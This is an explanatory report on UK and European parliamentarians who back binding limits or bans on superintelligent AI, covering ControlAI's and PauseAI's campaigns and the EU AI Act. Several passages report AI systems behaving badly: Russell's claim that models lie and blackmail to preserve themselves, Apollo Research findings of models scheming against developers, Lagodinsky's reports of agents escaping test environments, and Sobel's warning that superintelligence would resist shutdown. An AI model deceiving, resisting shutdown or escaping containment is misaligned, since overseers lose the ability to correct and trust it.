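# Parliamentarians outside the United States who have endorsed binding limits on superintelligent AI

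## What the campaigns ask for and what a signature commits a parliamentarian to

Since 2023, campaign groups in several countries have asked legislators to endorse binding limits on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and more recently some have asked for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across most tasks. The largest and best documented of these campaigns is British. By the late summer of 2026 more than 125 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding regulation, according to the Labour MP Alex Sobel in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. In September a smaller group of just over 70 MPs and peers (members of the unelected House of Lords) asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel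 has introduced a bill to impose such a ban, but the government does not support it, and no law has followed. When Burnham set out his plans on 30 November 2026, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for international guardrails and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, but did not propose a ban or a bill to regulate the most advanced models.

### The campaign groups

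ControlAI, which runs the British campaign, is a non-profit that writes draft laws, produces videos and seeks to influence policymakers, according to its *About Us* page. In the UK it is a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders, and in the US a 501(c)(4), a tax category for non-profits that may lobby. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, previously worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. In the German Bundestag's lobby register, ControlAI declares donations as its main source of funds for February to December 2025.

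PauseAI, a grassroots movement, campaigns for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, acknowledged its help in preparing the debate on AI safety that he opened on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. It later gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific and public consensus. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, told the Lords in January 2026 that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed the second text.

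### What "superintelligence" covers

Foster was speaking in a Lords debate on 29 January 2026 about an international moratorium. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, described superintelligence as AI that "becomes far superior to the best human brains" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Tarassenko, who sits with no party, preferred a five-level scale from researchers at Google DeepMind, on which a level-one system matches an unskilled person and a level-five system outperforms everyone. The scale also separates narrow systems, built for one job, from general ones. By that measure narrow superintelligence already exists, because AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is at level five. Tarassenko said general AI was still at level one. The campaigners want to stop general superintelligence and do not object to AlphaFold.

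Their reason is the risk of losing control of the AI. Sobel argues that such a system would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself, so no country could own it the way countries own weapons, and it would be "a threat actor in its own right". Others doubt that such a system is close, or that anyone can yet know whether it is. In a written answer in December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for technology, cited "considerable debate and uncertainty" but said the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

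Everyday descriptions of superintelligence are enough for a debate, but a criminal offence needs a definition a court can apply. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to subvert or sideline the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a specialised hacking system might meet it without outthinking people at anything else, while a system that surpassed every living scientist but posed no danger to the state would not.

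ControlAI defined superintelligence differently in an earlier proposal for an emergency power to shut down data centres. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the US bill to ban superintelligence uses another definition, covering any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or that could wipe out humanity or strip it of power. Two legislators who both favour "a ban on superintelligence" may therefore want to ban different systems.

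### Why campaigners want law

Most leading AI companies say they take safety seriously, but Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the Labour peer who opened the January debate, made the usual argument that their promises are not enough because each company feels it must move faster to keep up with its competitors. He cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. If the heads of these companies see their position this way, a promise by one of them cannot do much, because the company that keeps it falls behind those that don't. A law that applies to all of them at once removes that disadvantage, at least within one country.

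The other complaint is that inspection is voluntary. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before and after release, but only under voluntary agreements with the companies, as Tarassenko pointed out. A peer made the same point to ministers in July 2026, in the proceedings published as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that the institute has no power to compel anyone to engage with it. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied in January, thought the arrangement was working. She said AISI had tested more than 30 models and companies had used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. That is decent evidence that companies cooperate under present conditions, but not that a company would cooperate if it had a dangerous model and a commercial reason to keep the testers out, which is the case the campaigners worry about. Under ControlAI's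 draft bill, compliance with a voluntary code is explicitly no defence to a charge of deliberately developing superintelligence.

### How the demands rise

The mildest step a legislator can take is to agree that superintelligence would be dangerous without asking for anything specific. Ministers can go this far, and Narayan more or less did.

Binding regulation goes further by setting legal requirements, such as compulsory testing or licensing, with penalties for breaking them. Companies may keep building more powerful models if they meet the requirements. One example of such regulation is Tarassenko's proposal that the government consult on giving AISI a statutory basis and on legally requiring companies to open their models for testing.

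Prohibition is different because no precaution makes the activity lawful. Under ControlAI's draft, intentionally developing superintelligence, or recklessly risking doing so, is an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The Future of Life Institute's version is less strict because it would lapse once scientists and the public were satisfied.

The most ambitious demand is for an international treaty that would extend the prohibition to other countries, but some legislators would find it easier to accept than a ban at home. Lord Markham, a Conservative, objected in January to a "one-sided moratorium" that would constrain Britain while North Korea carried on. A treaty that bound every country would meet at least part of that objection, though he doubted that one could, because he thought superintelligence much easier to hide than a nuclear programme. Baroness Neville-Jones, also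 a Conservative, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but did not think it possible in the short term, with Donald Trump in the White House. Not every international agreement involves a ban. The "Manchester Compact" that Burnham wants from the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, would rest on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

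### What the statement commits a signatory to

The text that British parliamentarians sign, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, has three short paragraphs. In the first, the signatory notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, which commits the signatory to little more than the fact that these people have said this. In the second, the signatory claims that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, whereas superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, the signatory calls on Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

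The three paragraphs do not define superintelligence or specify a regulator, a penalty or a date, and they do not use the words "ban" or "treaty". A parliamentarian could accept every line and still vote against a prohibition. Tarassenko's view that a moratorium "would be unenforceable" is compatible with the text. So is the view of Lord Patel, another peer without a party, who said that moratoriums will not work but wanted regulation in cooperation with other countries. Believing that superintelligence would compromise global security commits a parliamentarian to supporting a ban only if they also think a ban would stop it, which Tarassenko and Patel doubt.

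Supporters of the campaign have not always distinguished what parliamentarians signed from what ControlAI proposes. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who signed the statement, told the Lords in January that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed its proposals: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before deployment, and licences. The parliamentarians had signed the three-paragraph statement, not this list. ControlAI's page for public signatures, *Sign our open statement*, has a similar problem. Its text is much stronger than the parliamentarians' statement, calling for rules "to prevent the development of dangerous AI models", and a line below it mentions the 100+ UK lawmakers who have supported "our statement about AI Risk". A visitor could easily suppose that the lawmakers had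 signed the stronger text. Sobel was more careful in his article, where he wrote that the coalition recognised a threat and supported binding regulations.

| Text | Who has backed it | Binding rules | Ban on superintelligence | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign statement | More than 125 UK parliamentarians | Yes | No | No |
| Open statement | Members of the public | Yes | Only of "dangerous AI models", undefined | No |
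| Shutdown amendment | 11 MPs | Emergency power over data centres | No | No |
| Sobel's bill | Sobel, and the signatories of the September letter | Yes, on the inputs and skills that lead to superintelligence | Yes | Ministers must seek one |
| September letter | More than 70 MPs and peers | Through the bill | Yes | Yes, through the G20 |

The "promise" in the statement is the one Labour made in its 2024 general election manifesto, to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won but has not introduced a bill. Clement-Jones complained in January 2026 that Parliament had seen "neither consultation nor draft legislation". In July a minister was still defending what the government calls context-specific regulation, under which existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While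 UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under Burnham either, some weeks into the autumn.

Labour's pledge to regulate AI was useful to the campaign. A Labour MP who signs is asking the party to do what it told voters it would do, which lets the MP criticise it loyally, and an opposition member can point to a broken pledge. The pledge doesn't support calls for a ban, because it covers only regulation.

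### What each parliamentary act costs

ControlAI invites any MP or peer who is happy to have their name and face on its site to sign its statement by sending "a quick email". The statement has no standing in Parliament, so no minister has to answer it and nobody votes on it.

Giving a speech takes more effort than signing, if only in preparation. It goes into the official record under the speaker's name, and a minister has to reply. Still, the debates that campaigners have secured on the subject decide nothing. Mohamed's took place in Westminster Hall, a second chamber for MPs where the rules allow no vote on the topic, and the Lords discussed Hunt's question in speeches of about four minutes each. But a speech leaves room for reservations. Unlike a list of signatures, the record of the January debate shows which peers wanted a moratorium and which wanted something else.

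To co-sponsor an amendment, a legislator has to support exact legal wording attached to a bill that the government intends to pass. Far fewer parliamentarians have done this than have joined the campaign's list. Eleven MPs backed the shutdown power when Sobel proposed adding it to the government's cyber security bill, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, and the government did not endorse it. The difference is not all due to reluctance, since peers, who make up a large part of the campaign's list, cannot put their names to amendments in the Commons.

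Presenting a bill commits an MP to a whole scheme, including its offences, penalties and definition of superintelligence. ControlAI has made this easier too, by preparing a full draft of an AI bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and offering it to any legislator willing to bring it forward.

Voting against one's own party is riskier than signing the campaign statement, and the statement does not oblige signatories to do it. Party managers, known as whips, can hold back an MP's promotion or suspend the MP from the parliamentary party. John McDonnell, who has signed both the campaign statement and the September letter, was one of seven Labour MPs suspended from the parliamentary party in July 2024 after they voted against the government over a limit on child benefits.

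### Ministers and backbench bills

Under the convention of collective responsibility, serving ministers may argue in private, but in public they must defend the government's agreed policy or resign. As long as that policy is context-specific regulation, a minister who signed a demand for a law on the most powerful systems would be publicly opposing it. Lloyd's answer in January shows how little ministers can say. She said that the government was "prepared to step up to the challenges of AI" and that she could not speculate about legislation. The absence of serving ministers from a list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of what they think. Former ministers are free to sign. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters, and 15 former ministers signed the September letter.

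Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no government post, can say what they like but have very little time to legislate. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, one brought by a legislator who is not a minister. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. It then needs a second reading, the first stage at which the Commons debates a bill's principle and can vote on it. The Commons reserves only a few Fridays a year for private members' bills, and those that won a place in an annual ballot go first. When time runs out, a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single shout of "Object" postpones a bill to another day.

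For example, on Friday 4 July 2025, a call of "Object" postponed a bill on the safety of multi-storey car parks to September and one on animal shelters to the following week; the next bill was moved to January (Parallel Parliament, 2025). No one had to give a reason. Bills that start in the Lords do little better. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), a peer's proposal for a general AI law, had its formal first reading on 4 March 2025, and Parliament's page for the bill lists no later stage.

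Backbench bills very rarely become law unless the government gives them time, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MPs bring them mostly to draw attention to a subject and make ministers state a position. Sobel's bill had that effect on the day he presented it, 8 September 2026, when *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

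## 2023 to 2026: members of the European Parliament

Sobel could present a bill as a backbench MP, but members of the European Parliament (MEPs) cannot, because with few exceptions only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may propose EU laws. MEPs amend the Commission's proposals and negotiate the final wording with the Council, where the national governments sit. They also pass non-binding resolutions. An MEP who wants limits on powerful AI therefore has the most influence while a suitable proposal is going through, as the draft AI Act was in the spring of 2023.

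### The letter of April 2023

Twelve MEPs published an open letter on "very powerful" AI on 17 April 2023, according to Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). All had formal roles on the EU's AI Act. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, were its rapporteurs, who draft the Parliament's position and negotiate on its behalf. Eight others were shadow rapporteurs, who follow a law for their political groups, and the remaining two were writing opinions on the Act for other committees. Three signatories each came from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the Greens, and two each from the social democrats (S&D), the liberals (Renew) and the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. The Parliament's other two groups at the time, the Left and the far-right Identity and Democracy, had no signatories.

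Tudorache, Benifei, Voss and colleagues (2023) wrote *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* in response to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, published less than three weeks earlier. They "took note" of that call without joining it. They shared some of its concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without saying which ones. The institute had warned of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans. The MEPs gave no such warning, and their letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". The Irish Independent's *MEPs say world leaders must agree principles for use of artificial intelligence* remarked that they did not spell out which challenges they saw coming. They came closest when they warned that inaction could widen the gap between the development of AI and "our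 ability to steer it".

The draft Act regulated AI by its use, with the strictest duties for high-risk uses. This suited models built for one purpose better than models that anyone could adapt to thousands. In their main promise, the twelve said they were determined to add rules for "foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

The MEPs' other requests went to people over whom they had no power. They asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Joe Biden, then US president, to convene a summit to agree principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They wanted EU and US officials to draft an agenda for it at the next meeting of their Trade and Technology Council. They also asked countries, including undemocratic ones, to show restraint, and companies to be more transparent and try to keep control of what they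 were building. The British government, rather than von der Leyen or Biden, convened a global summit at Bletchley Park that November.

### The rules in the AI Act

The Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024, with a chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter's strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines, roughly, as a danger to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread at scale. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may add models below the threshold if their capabilities or reach justify it.

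Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble lists dangers for developers to consider, including some similar to those the campaigners warn about, such as models that copy themselves and difficulty keeping AI aligned with human intentions.

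These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and as a last resort restrict the model or remove it from the European market. Before the powers began, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said they would let the EU request access to models when needed, as tportal's *Europa opet nije za stolom i zaostaje* reported. Britain's AISI needs companies' consent for such access. ControlAI's campaign statement asks Britain for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, and by that standard the EU already has what the British signatories want.

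The rules would very probably have gone into the Parliament's version of the Act without the letter, because the twelve signatories were writing that version and used the letter to announce what they meant to include. TNW reported at the time that the responsible committee hoped to settle its position by 26 April, nine days after the letter came out. The letter may have helped at the next stage, when the Parliament's negotiators held out against a push by the French, German and Italian governments in November 2023 for self-regulation of foundation models instead of binding rules. They could do so because the Act needed the Parliament's consent, whereas a British backbencher who signs a statement has no such hold over the government.

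The Act also does not ban superintelligence. Its outright prohibitions, such as those on social scoring and certain manipulative systems, concern how people use AI, not how capable it is. A company that trained a superintelligent model and offered it in Europe would have to test it and manage its risks, and the Commission could order it off the market, but building it would not be an offence. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and it does not cover models that never come to the European market. If a developer in another country lost control of a system during testing, the Act's strongest sanction, removal from the market, would therefore come too late or not apply at all.

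### Red lines and the call for a prohibition

Two of the twelve, Benifei and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, later supported an international campaign for binding "red lines", meaning uses of AI that no government should ever allow. More than 200 prominent figures and 70 organisations called for these limits in September 2025, at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Armangau's *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*.

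They wanted governments to agree the red lines by the end of 2026 and an independent body to ensure they were implemented. By that deadline, they hoped only that a General Assembly resolution would be under way and treaty negotiations would have begun. They left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested a few, such as barring AI from launching nuclear attacks, conducting mass surveillance or impersonating humans. They listed loss of human control among the dangers, but the prohibitions they suggested apply only to particular uses and would allow a superintelligent system that avoided those uses.

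A year later both MEPs were still arguing for a treaty. Benifei said the EU had "the power" to lead on one, in an interview reported in Euronews' *EU has 'the power' to lead on 'global treaty on AI'* (2026). Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Lagodinsky told the Parliament in October 2026 that "we need a strategic AI restraint treaty".

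The Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence came out in October 2025, a month after the red lines. It targets the technology's development, while the red lines target particular uses. "Several British and European parliamentarians" signed, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. That phrase could mean MEPs or members of national parliaments, so it is poor evidence of support in the European Parliament. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also signed, but wrote that the call was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

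### PauseAI's meeting in Brussels

Russell put the case to MEPs in person on 23 February 2026, at a meeting in the Parliament's Brussels building where PauseAI argued for a halt. PauseAI's own account, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, quotes four MEPs: Benifei; his S&D colleague Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament; the Czech centre-right member Ondřej Kolář; and the Belgian Green Saskia Bricmont. PauseAI did not identify the hosts or say how many MEPs attended.

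Russell told them that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control" and that historians might one day record it as the biggest moral failure of any government. He said AI systems had already shown themselves willing to lie, blackmail and even launch nuclear weapons to preserve their own existence. He also said most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence, and compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. PauseAI gives no source for the range, or for his claim that eight out of ten top researchers expect artificial general intelligence to bring a loss of control. Researchers' estimates of these risks vary a great deal with who is asked and how.

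Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, asked the MEPs to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. He called the AI Act important but said it "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to build such systems. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had just told a summit in India that the US would "totally reject global governance of AI". Fournes argued that Europe had power even without US cooperation. He said that the Paris climate agreement had survived years of American resistance, and that the machines for making the most advanced chips come from ASML in the Netherlands, with optics made by Carl Zeiss in Germany. The argument about chips is the stronger one, because developers anywhere need them. But using that leverage would mean restricting exports, and national governments decide on export licences.

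Kolář described the danger most strongly, saying "If we don't regulate the pace of development something terrible might happen" and calling AI "a great servant but a terrible master". Regulating the pace could equally mean a pause or making each new model wait for approval. Bricmont came closest to PauseAI's position when she said that political momentum was "gathering towards a moratorium on AI development", but she was describing the political mood, and her own suggestion was to work with the companies' chief executives on a framework. Benifei said loss of control was a real threat and "we need to deal with the risk". Negrescu wanted a global approach.

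No MEP quoted in PauseAI's account of the meeting endorsed a pause. PauseAI had good reason to quote one who did, and it claimed in its headline only that parliamentarians "acknowledge" the risks. About 100 people demonstrated outside the Parliament after the meeting.

### Letters and resolutions in 2026

Two letters from MEPs in 2026 had more signatories than the 2023 letter, but neither was about limiting superintelligence. The first followed Anthropic's announcement that its model Mythos was better than humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Thirty MEPs from six groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, asking for a European plan against AI-assisted hacking, faster repair of software flaws, and access to models like Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. One signatory, Markéta Gregorová, was rapporteur on the reform of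 the EU's cybersecurity law, so she, like the MEPs who wrote the 2023 letter, was in a position to write some of the requests into law. According to tportal, citing Politico, the Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, saying it had too little time to prepare.

In June 2026, Guzenina, Picierno, Negrescu and colleagues sent the second letter, *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, asking the Parliament's leaders for a permanent committee on AI and robotics. The 45 signatories are 16 members of the EPP, 15 of S&D, nine of Renew, four of the Left and one MEP without a group. Five are vice-presidents of the Parliament. The signatories mention superintelligence once, as something the US and China might reach in their race for technological leadership, and their main complaint is that Europe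 is falling behind. MEPs could sign this letter whether they feared superintelligence or wanted Europe to build it first, so its many signatures are weak evidence of support for limits.

The full Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and trade on 20 May 2026 by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, 2026). In paragraph 11 of the text (European Parliament, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, 2026), MEPs wanted the Commission to seek a worldwide "minimum floor of protections" against the gravest dangers. They proposed using existing voluntary initiatives, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They did not mention superintelligence, and they warned that "premature or excessive regulatory intervention"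 could harm innovation and investment. They did ask for tighter export controls on advanced AI, the kind of measure Fournes had in mind. Their stated reason was that other countries might use the technology for defence or surveillance.

Other votes that year help explain the large majority. In March the internal market and civil liberties committees voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. They did so because the technical standards that companies needed would not be ready in time. The postponement did not affect the duties for the most powerful models. Still, few of the MEPs who voted on AI that spring wanted new burdens on developers.

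The European Parliament voted by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, to consent to the EU joining the Council of Europe's international treaty on AI, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no upper limit on what developers may build. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has its own assembly of national parliamentarians (PACE). A PACE text warns of a "super" AI that could surpass human abilities and "escape human control, with disastrous consequences".

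### The autumn of 2026

The twelve MEPs had addressed their request for a summit to von der Leyen, who backed calls to slow the development of self-improving models more than three years later. She did so in her annual speech to the Parliament on 16 September 2026, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She cited the heads of the leading AI companies, who had told the EU that it was time "to pace the frontier". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay to that effect days earlier. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), her remedies amounted to inviting the companies for talks and working with Canada, Britain and others on testing models, and she proposed no new law to slow development.

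MEPs debated the subject on 22 October. Speakers broadly supported international cooperation, even with China, and several compared the risks to those of nuclear weapons. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, said "we have to start talking to people that we don't agree with". Alexandra Geese, a German Green, responded to Amodei's essay by saying that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". Lagodinsky wanted his restraint treaty to bind both the US and China and to build on the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary commitments that the G7 launched in 2023. He cited reports of AI agents escaping their test environments.

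The German conservative Axel Voss, another of the twelve from 2023, proposed global rules closer to the AI Act: mandatory tests before a system goes on sale, incident reports, liability for damage, and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Soares also reported that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member, had accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" when they asked for more regulation while European developers fell behind. She and Voss both belong to the EPP, so the disagreement about regulating AI exists within the Parliament's largest group as well as between left and right.

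The same debate showed how little MEPs can do when the other institutions are unwilling. The Commission had withdrawn a planned AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI claim compensation, and MEPs wanted it back. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who answered them, said the Commission had supported the directive but faced "a big reluctance by the Council", with no agreement in sight. If national governments would not accept a law on compensation, they seem unlikely to accept one that stopped companies from building their most valuable products.

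On 12 November the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in European institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. In it, MEPs called for an international agreement on technologies with consequences for global security and society, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). The resolution is not binding. MEPs added that safeguards should not hold back innovation or competitiveness (TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*).

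The nuclear comparison suits both Lagodinsky and Voss, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets them run reactors under inspection. An MEP could vote for an agreement on that model whether they wanted a ban on superintelligence or only inspections. The vote is weak evidence of support for either, since the resolution also covered electoral law, new rights in the EU's charter and an AI observatory for the Parliament's own committees, and MEPs voted on the whole text at once.

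## December 2024 to December 2025: how a UK campaign reached a hundred signatures

The MEPs who wrote to von der Leyen and Biden in 2023 were already negotiating a law, but British backbenchers had no bill to work on in late 2024 because the government had not introduced the one Labour had promised. ControlAI asked them individually to sign its campaign statement. It started with no signatories or contacts in Parliament, and about a year later it had more than 100 signatories.

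ControlAI thinks of its method as a funnel. Its staff write to lawmakers they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting and ask them to sign. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and help them act in Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza co-written by two members of a group allied with ControlAI, describes these steps.

### Cold emails and 45-minute briefings

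Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians and gave most of the briefings. García Martínez (2025) explained in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she first looked for people with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Writing to everyone else worked better than she had expected. If people did not answer, she wrote again, because busy parliamentarians may only deal with the top of their inbox. She says nobody got angry and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleagues might be interested, and if she had trouble reaching one, she asked for an introduction.

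She found that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. Few had anyone who could research it for them. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. For many, the 45-minute briefing was probably their first long conversation about the risks of AI.

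García Martínez thought parliamentarians would not believe a stranger from a campaign group who told them AI could cause human extinction, so she started by handing them the 2023 expert statement that the campaign text cites and letting them read the names. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She could then ask why the people building the technology were worried about it.

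She explained that developers train AI systems on data instead of programming them line by line, so they do not fully understand what they have made. She used an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to show that models can scheme against their developers. She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety before the public uses them. To show that voters cared, she brought newspaper articles and a YouGov poll done with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. The comparison with bridges is a good argument for binding regulation but a weaker one for prohibition, because bridges are regulated rather than banned.

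Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is a fair reply, although sincere people can still be wrong about the risk. A staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian said a company's board would stop any unacceptable project.

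ControlAI then asked parliamentarians to sign the statement. MPs and staff who saw it early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez kept the word, though she admits she sometimes doubted the campaign would work. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed.

García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first signatures were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to be alone on the list. The number of supporters grew steadily from about ten to between 40 and 50 as she gave more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues to ControlAI, and MPs found it easier to sign when they saw people they trusted among the names.

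One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation. ControlAI always meant a signature to be a first step. García Martínez writes that as supporters learned about the subject, ControlAI could talk to them more directly about a prohibition.

The next step was a public statement on extinction risk from superintelligence. By lgonza's count, the briefings led to 20, so at most about one signatory in six had made one. The last step, action in Parliament, led to two Lords debates in January 2026 and a proposed amendment that March.

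### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI's British branch was gathering signatures at the same time for a separate open letter, published on 29 August 2025, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking promises about AI safety. Google and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, agreeing to be open about how they test their models and whether governments take part.

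Google had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short document called a model card 22 days later and added details of specific tests on 28 April, according to TIME. The longer version said that unnamed outside testers had examined the model. In early April, Google's head of product for Gemini had said that the release was "experimental" and that the report would follow at full launch. By then Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

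PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) argued that a model has been deployed if anyone can use it, whatever the company calls it. It asked Google DeepMind to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state which governments and independent organisations had tested each model and when. It also cited Hinton and Bengio for the claim that advanced AI has a 10% or greater chance of causing human extinction. It did not ask for a law, a pause or a ban.

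Press reports on the day gave 60 parliamentarians as signatories, while PauseAI UK's page lists 63, so a few probably signed late. The 63 comprise 14 MPs, 22 members of the Lords (two of them bishops) and 27 members of the devolved legislatures. Eight of the MPs were from the Green Party or Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, and only three were Labour. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their own MPs asking them to sign, but more peers and devolved members signed than MPs. At least four people, Browne, Kidron, Lake and Swayne, also signed ControlAI's statement, so adding the two lists would count some supporters twice.

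Google DeepMind denied breaking its word. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that its models go through "rigorous safety checks", including by Britain's AISI and other outside testers. The dispute is partly about wording, because the commitments call for independent testing "as appropriate" and for disclosure of "how, if at all" governments are involved, which gives companies a lot of discretion. The complaint about openness seems stronger than any complaint about testing, because Google had refused for months to say whether AISI had seen the model.

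Google answered that question when the letter was coming out. It told TIME that AISI had received the model only after the public release, and it named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This met part of the third request for one model. Neither Nolan nor TIME reports a promise from Google to do the same for future models or to set a timetable.

Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation", but signatories did not have to agree with him. A parliamentarian who thinks voluntary commitments work well enough still has a good reason to complain when a company breaks one, so signing this letter is weaker evidence of support for a law than signing ControlAI's statement.

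### The hundredth name

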